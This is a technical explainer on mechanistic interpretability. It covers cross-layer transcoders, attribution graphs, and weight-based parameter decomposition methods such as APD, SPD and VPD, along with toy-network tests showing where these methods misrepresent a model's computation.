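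Here $a^\ell$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the prediction of that layer's true MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training fits all layers together by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

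In the second loss, $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty acts roughly as a count of active features.

This keeps the penalty low for features that write to many layers. For example, if $c\,a=2$, a feature with four decoder vectors of length 1, whose joined length is 2, has a penalty of $\tanh(4)\approx1.0$, in units of $\lambda$. Four single-layer features doing the same work would have a total penalty of $4\tanh(2)\approx3.9$. This difference favors merging copies of a feature during training, but it can also favor skipping steps that the model really takes.

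A single CLT feature can represent a step that the model spreads over several MLPs. However, one activation sets the feature's strength in every layer it writes to, so its contribution to layer 12 is always a fixed multiple of its contribution to layer 3. If the model passes the feature on only under some further condition, the CLT needs another feature to represent that condition. The addition example applies here too, since each CLT feature also has just one threshold. CLTs approximate only MLPs, so the dictionary doesn't cover attention.

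### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues construct a more exact version, the local replacement model, for a particular prompt.

To build the local model, they first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The local model treats these as constants, so it can't explain why the original model attended to one token rather than another, which is a serious gap on some prompts. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. With these terms, the local model reproduces every activation and output on the prompt exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the CLT computes its outputs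 through the same steps as the original model.

The only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds. The graph has a node for each active feature at each token, each input token, each error term and each likely output token. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top}J_\ell\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

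The virtual weight $w$ is a sum over the layers where $s$ writes to the residual stream before $t$ reads from it. For each such layer $\ell$, the Jacobian $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes from that layer to $t$, both directly along the stream and through attention heads.

For example, let the stream have two dimensions, and let $t$ be a feature in layer 3 with encoder vector $(2,-1)$. On the same token, a layer-1 feature $s$ has activation 3. It writes along $(0.5,0.2)$ at layer 1 and $(0.3,0.4)$ at layer 2. If we ignore normalisation and attention for now, the virtual weight is

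$$w_{s\to t}=(0.5,0.2)\cdot(2,-1)+(0.3,0.4)\cdot(2,-1)=0.8+0.2=1$$

The edge is therefore $3\times1=3$. Anything $s$ writes at layer 3 or later comes too late to affect $t$.

Now add a feature $u$ on an earlier token, with activation 4, which writes along $(0,1)$ at layer 1 only. A head in layer 2 gives that token an attention weight of 0.5, and the head's value and output matrices together swap the two coordinates, so each unit of $u$'s activation adds $(0.5,0)$ at $t$'s token. The virtual weight is again 1, so the edge is 4. If error terms contribute $-1$ and nothing else reaches $t$, its total input is $3+4-1=6$.

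Edges explain the value of $t$ on this prompt, but they don't always give the effect of removing a feature. Suppose the threshold of $t$ is 2.5. Removing $u$ lowers the input from 6 to 2, which turns $t$ off, so the value of $t$ drops by 6 even though the edge from $u$ is only 4.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

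$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning the graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence remaining among those nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other can both be kept. The node threshold is also a choice, and it changes the size of the graph. For one prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, and 70% left 27.

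People then group similar nodes by hand. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the grouped graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, to the output. The grouped graph is much easier to read than the raw one, but it depends on a person's judgement about which features belong together.

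A more ambitious goal is a single graph for all prompts. Along the residual stream, virtual weights don't depend on the input, so one could in principle read the connections straight from them. In practice, millions of features share the stream and have accidental connections. Many of the very largest positive weights in the 18-layer model linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how much the source $i$ is active when the target $j$ is:

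$$V'_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

More of the top connections then made sense. But the filter discards an important kind of connection, in which one feature always prevents another from becoming active. The two features never occur together, so their weight becomes zero.

### Shorter paths and what they hide

The main argument for CLTs over per-layer transcoders is that they produce simpler graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct completion is "Denmark", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT graph collapsed them into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for a capital-city analogy, using a CLT shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. McDougall and colleagues found that, on an acronym prompt, CLT graphs for a Gemma 3 model needed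 fewer nodes than per-layer graphs to account for the same influence.

Such chains of copies help a model preserve information across layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, and normalisation divides by that norm. If the norm grew by 10% per layer, a feature written once would have only about half its relative strength seven layers later. Later layers must therefore amplify the information that the model still needs. A CLT can represent all of this amplification with one feature. This also makes tracing more reliable, because a chain of seven features breaks if the dictionary for any one layer lacks its copy.

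But the model still performs repeated amplification, and a CLT graph can hide interactions within it. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforced each other in later layers. None of this appeared in the CLT graph. We can't tell from the two graphs alone whether the original model works this way, in which case the CLT reached the right answer through a different mechanism, or whether the exchange is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders and leaving it out is an improvement.

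### The cost of writing to every later layer

With $L$ layers, per-layer transcoders need $L$ decoder matrices. A CLT needs one for each pair of a source layer and a target layer that isn't earlier:

$$L+(L-1)+\cdots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices instead of 16, and a 60-layer model needs 1,830 instead of 60. The number of encoder matrices stays at $L$.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so full decoders for those features hold about 18 billion weights, compared with about one billion in the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Draye and colleagues compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

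Only active features contribute to a prediction, so software that skips the inactive ones can make computing time grow roughly in line with depth, which is slower than the growth in the number of weights. The weights still have to fit in memory. Google released per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes weakly causal crosscoders for all sizes, but these cover just four layers of each model.

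A CLT can need fewer features than per-layer transcoders, which partly offsets the extra decoder vectors each feature requires. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training budget, CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on some measures and roughly matched them on others. They also suggested a more efficient design, in which all features share one learned linear map between each pair of layers instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer. Many researchers still use per-layer transcoders for larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, used them to build attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

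## Decomposing weight matrices into components

Parameter decomposition, unlike a transcoder, keeps the original network and splits its weights into pieces. Any combination of the pieces is a set of weights that the same architecture can run with the same nonlinearities. The procedure works on any weight matrix, so it can be applied to attention as well as MLPs.

Decomposing weight matrices into components relies on the fact that a network doesn't use all of its weights on every input. If part of a matrix reads a direction absent from the current activation, that part contributes nothing. The weights leading out of a ReLU neuron also contribute nothing when the neuron is off. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but if we write all the network's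 weights as one long vector, the stored fact should correspond to a single vector that forms part of it. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

### Four requirements

Let $\theta$ be the long vector of all the weights. A decomposition writes it as a sum of components, each a vector of the same length:

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

In the most recent version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four properties:

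- The components add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The needed components still give the right output whichever of the others we remove, wholly or partly.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Leaving out a requirement allows useless decompositions. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component, and every input would need only that one. If there were no limit on how many components an input needs, the list of individual weights mentioned earlier would qualify.

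The third requirement matters when components' effects cancel. Suppose the correct output on some input is 10, and three components contribute 10, +3 and −3. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 10, so a test that removes everything supposedly unneeded at once would count both as unneeded. But removing only the +3 component gives 7, and removing only the −3 component gives 13. A stricter test that also removes them separately would count both as needed, because the model's computation involves both.

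A decomposition tested only by removing all unneeded components at once can be fabricated. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hypothetical example with one component for each training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its text and counts as needed only there. One more component, never needed, makes the components sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the model's internals. It passes the test perfectly, but it fails when the components for other texts are only partly removed, because they interfere with the one in use.

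The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should be enough for both. Without that guarantee, explanations of single prompts might never combine into an explanation of the model.

### From gradients to random masks

The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dates from January 2025. It asked for components that add up to the weights, that are simple, and of which each input needs few. Each training step runs the network twice. After the first run, APD estimates the importance of each component from gradients, using the approximation

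$$f(\theta)-f(\theta-P_c)\approx\nabla_\theta f\cdot P_c$$

where $f$ is an output of the network. It then keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores, runs the network with only those, and trains them to match the original output. To be exact, $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

APD measures simplicity by rank, the number of independent input directions that a matrix responds to. A rank-one matrix responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so APD penalises each component matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its directions.

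Every component in this design was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. The results also depended heavily on $k$. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey told Filan that the team could search for a good value because they already knew the right answer for their toy models, whereas nobody would know it for a real model.

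Gradients were another problem, because they measure only the effect of a small change. Suppose an attention head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 8 and 0, so that the first gets an attention weight of 0.9997. If one component supplies the whole score of 8, removing it would lower that weight to 0.5, but the drop estimated from the gradient is only about 0.003.

Finally, the simplicity penalty on singular values made components too small, by about 10% in toy models of superposition. Other components then had to make up the missing weight, so the penalty worked against the requirement that the components sum to the original weights.

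In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more stable method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Given an activation $a$, subcomponent $c$ computes the dot product $v_c\cdot a$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

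SPD replaces gradient scores and the choice of $k$ with causal importance, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for how far the model depends on subcomponent $c$ on a given input. Measuring this directly would take too many experiments, so a small network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from $v_c\cdot a$. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. With importance 0.8, its mask falls somewhere between 0.8 and 1, and with importance 0 it can take any value. The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero. An importance should therefore stay high only if the output would suffer from a lower one.

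The penalty applies to the importances, not to the sizes of the matrices, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents. Lowering an importance from 1 to 0.95 only lets the mask remove up to 5% of that subcomponent. Random masks also leave most subcomponents partly on, so training can correct a subcomponent whose predicted importance is wrongly zero. In APD, training corrected only the selected components. The penalty's strength still needs tuning, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found that it needs much less precise tuning than $k$.

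If two subcomponents do the same job, ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. Ablating both does, so at least one must have high causal importance, but the definition doesn't determine which.

Other weight decompositions rely on the effects of small changes to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient for each input. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) pairs the main directions of the activations entering a matrix with the main directions of the gradients at its output. Each pair forms a rank-one matrix, and the method estimates how sharply the model's loss curves along it, averaged over a dataset. This is meant to separate weights that store memorised text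 from those that support more general behaviour. Neither method has to learn masks, but both, like APD, can incorrectly estimate the effect of removing a component completely.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random masks test typical removals, so they can miss a serious error. In the example with +3 and −3, two independent random masks produce an error of $3(r_1-r_2)$, whose root mean square is about 1.2, while the worst choice of masks produces an error of 3. The gap widens with many such pairs, because random errors partly cancel while the errors from worst-case masks add up.

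When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models with only random masks, a search could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random. Their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, therefore includes such a search in training. In the post announcing the work, they report that the search also seemed important for identifying which nodes the output depended on when they drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes.

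VPD writes each matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l=\sum_c u_c^l(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l$$

The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact. It can have a high rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. To prevent this, VPD fixes the remainder's importance at 0, which means the model has to work with or without it. A further penalty keeps the remainder small.

A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations entering every matrix in the model. It also uses later tokens in the text. Each of SPD's small networks received only one subcomponent's activation, which isn't enough to predict its importance if a later layer cancels that subcomponent's effect.

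Judging by its dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model in the main experiment. A helper this large might do some of the computing itself by selecting exactly the subcomponents that give the right answer. The masks make that difficult because the helper sets only the lower limit of each mask, so it can force a subcomponent to stay on but can't force it off.

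Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Total importance, $\sum g^p$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Frequency minimality | Extra cost for subcomponents used often | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
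| Remainder | Mean squared size of the entries of $\Delta$ | $10^7$ |

For the adversarial loss, an optimiser adjusts the numbers $r$ in the mask formula to make the output as wrong as possible. Each token position has its own masks, so the model in effect runs with different weights at each position. A new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so training carries the same $r$ over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. This could leave the search stuck with weak masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with a new, longer search on each batch. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from making ordinary cases worse to improve the worst ones.

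The exponent $p$ in the importance penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty is easier to optimise when $p$ is high, but it more closely approximates the number of subcomponents in use as $p$ gets lower.

The frequency penalty deals with a weakness in using rank to measure simplicity. Two subcomponents that write in the same direction can merge without raising the rank:

$$u v_1^\top+u v_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

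A merged subcomponent may do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance penalty does not favor separating the jobs. If each job occurs at four different positions in a batch, the total importance is 8 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each.

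The new penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total importance $s$ by a logarithm, giving $s\log_2(1+s)$. The penalty is then $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ for the merged version and $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$ for the separate ones. One argument for the logarithm is that a frequently used subcomponent must be specified more precisely, since any error in it affects more outputs. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

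Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one matrix, or extend over several layers. An optional last step therefore groups subcomponents into full components. It looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is in use, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of $k$. The other term charges for the size of each group in use, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters.

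Merging two subcomponents removes one name from the description whenever both are in use, but adds an unneeded matrix whenever only one is. Suppose there are 1,024 groups and two equally common subcomponents. If each is in use half the time that the other is, merging them shortens the description only when $\alpha$ is below 5. If they coincide 90% of the time, the limit is 45. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs at random, strongly favouring merges that give the shortest description. It then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

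The algorithm groups subcomponents based only on their use at the same token, so it can't detect when a query at one token works with a key at another, as often happens in attention. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the groups, because most subcomponents were understandable without them.

### A four-layer language model in pieces

The main experiment applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on general text. VPD decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. It did not decompose the remaining weights, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

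Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 that were "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 had an importance above zero, which is 2.1% of those alive and about nine per matrix.

| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | In use per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
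| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Surprisingly few subcomponents are alive. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, but in layer 1 the query matrix has only 15 live subcomponents and the key matrix 48. Unless the trained matrices have unusually low rank, the live subcomponents can't add up to them, and the rest of the weights must lie in the remainder and in subcomponents that the method treats as almost never needed. The account of the model therefore depends on the claim that those weights can be removed, as well as on the subcomponents it keeps.

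This is a small model by current standards. According to *Weights Read and Write Features*, VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing.

### Discrete mechanisms and rank-one parts

The approach assumes that networks have separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network using all of its mechanisms equally on every input could not be divided into functional units. They add that one has to accept that true mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

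Filan asked Sharkey whether the method works because a correct decomposition exists, or whether it just finds a convenient description. Sharkey was undecided. He suggested that even in a toy model, which someone designed with a right answer in mind, the designer's explanation may be better than other explanations only because it is shorter and simpler. For a network that nobody designed, there may be no correct answer beyond the shortest explanation.

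Filan also wondered whether whole layers might satisfy the requirements. Sharkey replied that they would if every neuron were active on every input. But such a network would apply the same linear transformation to every input, so there would be nothing to separate. This answers the extreme case well, but real networks probably lie in between, with parts that matter a lot on some inputs and slightly on many others. VPD's importances are nearly yes-or-no, so they describe such parts poorly. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest predicting a sliding cut-off instead, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account of an input or a longer, more accurate one.

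If the aim is the shortest description, the result depends on how we measure length, and rank is a doubtful measure. Copying a vector unchanged has the same rank as rotating and stretching it in a complicated way, if both act on the same number of dimensions. Using rank also biases the result towards mechanisms that stay within one layer. Sharkey told Filan that his team was not fully happy with rank, and the frequency penalty fixes only one of its problems. A short list of weights also doesn't guarantee a simple computation, because the pieces still interact at the nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

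Rank-one pieces can also be too small. Some models place the days of the week in order around a circle. An operation on that circle is simpler to describe as acting on a plane than as seven separate rules. A rotation of the plane has rank two, so VPD must split it into two subcomponents, which only the grouping step can recombine.

Grouping afterwards also has a drawback. Suppose the +3 and −3 pieces from the earlier example belong to one mechanism. Its net contribution is zero, so removing the whole mechanism would do no harm, but VPD removes the pieces separately, so it has to count both as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that their test is stricter than necessary in such cases and don't know how much this matters in practice. Grouping during training might solve the problem.

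### How much robustness to demand

A search for the worst possible masks can also reject a good decomposition. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little interference. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. If the search removes all the negative contributions and keeps the positive ones, the sum rises to about 50. This changes the output greatly, even though none of those circuits was doing anything useful.

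VPD's evaluation therefore uses the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so the search has to find a flaw that affects many inputs and can't exploit noise on a single one. Bushnaq and colleagues also propose that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would want to make in practice. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents a model uses for biology and expect its other behaviour to stay the same. That choice of subcomponents is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text.

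The main decomposition meets the stricter standard only when the search is short. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the right proportions therefore has a very large effect on the output.

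These figures don't show how much of the damage comes from harmless noise and how much from real errors in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable. They also concede that unused circuits play a small part in the computation, so an account that omits them is only mostly faithful. "Mostly faithful" seems a fair description of the goal, but it sets no numerical threshold, and a decomposition may be faithful enough for one use but not another.

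### Dependence on the training data

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, but it needs data to decide which of them belong together. Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is running. Treating them as one component adds no complexity and reduces the number of components in use, so the method might merge them. Sharkey answered that whether they belong together depends on which function of the car we want to explain. If the purpose is to get from one place to another and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing. He agreed that the inputs must include situations in which one part is used without the other.

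The same difficulty arises in language models with circuits that are always active. In the online discussion of VPD, one respondent accepted that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token of every prompt. Circuits that always occur together are just as hard to separate.

This resembles the problem with sparse autoencoders, whose features can reflect which things happen to occur together in the text. Parameter decomposition is less prone to it, because its pieces must add up to the weights and the model must keep working without the unneeded ones. Structure in the data that the model doesn't use therefore shouldn't produce pieces of its own. But the method can still fail to separate two parts of the model if the data has too little variety. Its dependence on the data may also be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running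 VPD on a narrow set of texts, which would find only the subcomponents relevant to them and might take much less compute.

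## Tests on small networks whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the true steps a language model follows, but researchers can write down the algorithm for a network of a few neurons and then check whether a method recovers it. In such tests, both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders have described computations that the network doesn't perform. Parameter decomposition has done better on its own toy models, but for one of them, the answer assumed to be correct turned out to be doubtful.

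### A data point that only the transcoder memorised

Olah used a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate needs two neurons. In the data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned features that almost exactly match the layer's own neurons.

Olah then repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which adds

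$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output, where $s$ and $b$ are constants. This feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The features for the first three coordinates also rotated, so that they were no longer active on $p$. The layer has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

The transcoder memorises a point $p$ only if its training data repeats $p$ and training penalises active features. The memorising feature reduces the number of features active on $p$ from three to one each time $p$ appears. The total reduction in the penalty depends on the repetition rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty, and Olah found that this product controlled how much the transcoder memorised.

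In a simplified example, suppose the memorising feature is $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$, and the feature for the first coordinate applies a ReLU to $x_1-(x_2+x_3)/2$, with matching features for the second and third. This transcoder matches the layer exactly on $p$ and $(1,0,0)$. But on $(1,1,0)$ the layer outputs $(1,1,0)$ and the transcoder outputs $(0.5,0.5,0)$. Inputs with two active coordinates are rare in sparse data, so the error hardly affects the training loss.

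Language models probably memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for them, so a memorising feature isn't always a mistake. But the transcoder's memorising features look the same whether they are faithful or mistaken.

### Matching the Jacobian

The layer and the transcoder agree on $p$ itself, but they respond differently to small changes around it. In the layer, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. Restricted to those coordinates and with $s=1$, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

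$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output error is zero, but the squared differences between the matrices add up to 6.

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is closely tied to the weights. It is a sum over the neurons that are active on the input:

$$J(x)=\sum_{k\ \mathrm{active}}w^{\mathrm{out}}_k\,(w^{\mathrm{in}}_k)^\top$$

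Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian therefore describes what the weights do on an input and doesn't depend on arbitrary choices in how one writes them down.

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing both matrices in full would be very expensive, but multiplying them by random vectors $v$ gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant:

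$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2\;\propto\;\mathbb E_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

With this penalty the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

One known weakness of the penalty is that a transcoder can adjust its gradients without changing its outputs much. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-99.9)$ has a slope of 100 at $x=1$ but an activation of only 0.1, so it adds little to a penalty on total activation. The tanh penalty described earlier reduces this problem.

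Superposition causes the other problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating it should give the Jacobian one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy the nine small ones too. Olah therefore wants a closer match but not an exact one, and there is no rule yet for how close it should be. The note presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence.

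Olah also distinguishes unfaithful explanations from merely complicated ones, and considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem. Approximating a continuous quantity with many separate features makes an explanation longer, but a reader can still learn true things about the model from it.

### A two-step circuit flattened into one step

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is $+1$ for true or $-1$ for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, giving layer 0 four neurons:

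$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. When both XORs are true, the four values add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1, and $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so no superposition complicates the result.

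The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. Like the real neuron, the per-layer transcoder for layer 1 read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it was active only on the four inputs that make the whole expression true.

With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 and used only eight in layer 0. Four of them each detected one of the four true inputs and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. A graph drawn from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate values, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

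Some readers asked whether this matters, since one layer can compute the function. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and that this model used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$.

That suggestion is easy to try with a hand-built lookup table. The feature

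$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12(a-b+c-d)-1\big)$$

equals 1 on the true input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 on the other 15. Four such features, one for each true input, add up to $i$ on all 16. But on $(0.5,-0.5,1,-1)$ the network gives 0 and the table gives 0.5. The trained CLT may behave somewhat differently away from its training data, but a one-step table like this does make wrong predictions.

### Why the penalty favours early features

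The shortcut adds little to the CLT's sparsity penalty because the penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 in each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt9=3$. While the penalty is still roughly proportional to length, writing to nine layers adds about 3 units, not 9. The ninth layer adds only $3-\sqrt8\approx0.17$, whereas a separate feature for that layer would add a full unit. As tanh levels off, additional layers add even less. Some CLTs instead fix the number of active features, and in those, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

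A one-step version of a deep computation usually needs more features than the original has neurons. However, the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so it does little to discourage a large lookup table with one or two active entries per input.

The most direct fix would be to sum the lengths for each layer, so that nine layers count as 9 units. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but hadn't tried it. One reader trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models with summed lengths and saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may explain this, because once a feature is strongly active, the penalty is close to its maximum whether the length inside the tanh is 3 or 9. A separate tanh for each layer would avoid that cap.

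The researchers also suggested letting features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a window of five layers, a CLT would need at most 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. This would prevent long shortcuts but not short ones. Another option is to penalise uneven numbers of active features across layers, but this could make the CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. They also proposed rewarding features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer.

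### Signs of the same failure in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

To look for the effect in real models, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every depth. The researchers then drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. In the CLT graphs, features in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of the positive contribution to the most likely token, while in the per-layer graphs, each layer's contribution grew roughly in proportion to its depth.

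Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT could also produce them, since it is meant to represent a persistent feature only once. Concentration in early layers could mean either that the CLT merged copies of a feature or that it skipped real steps.

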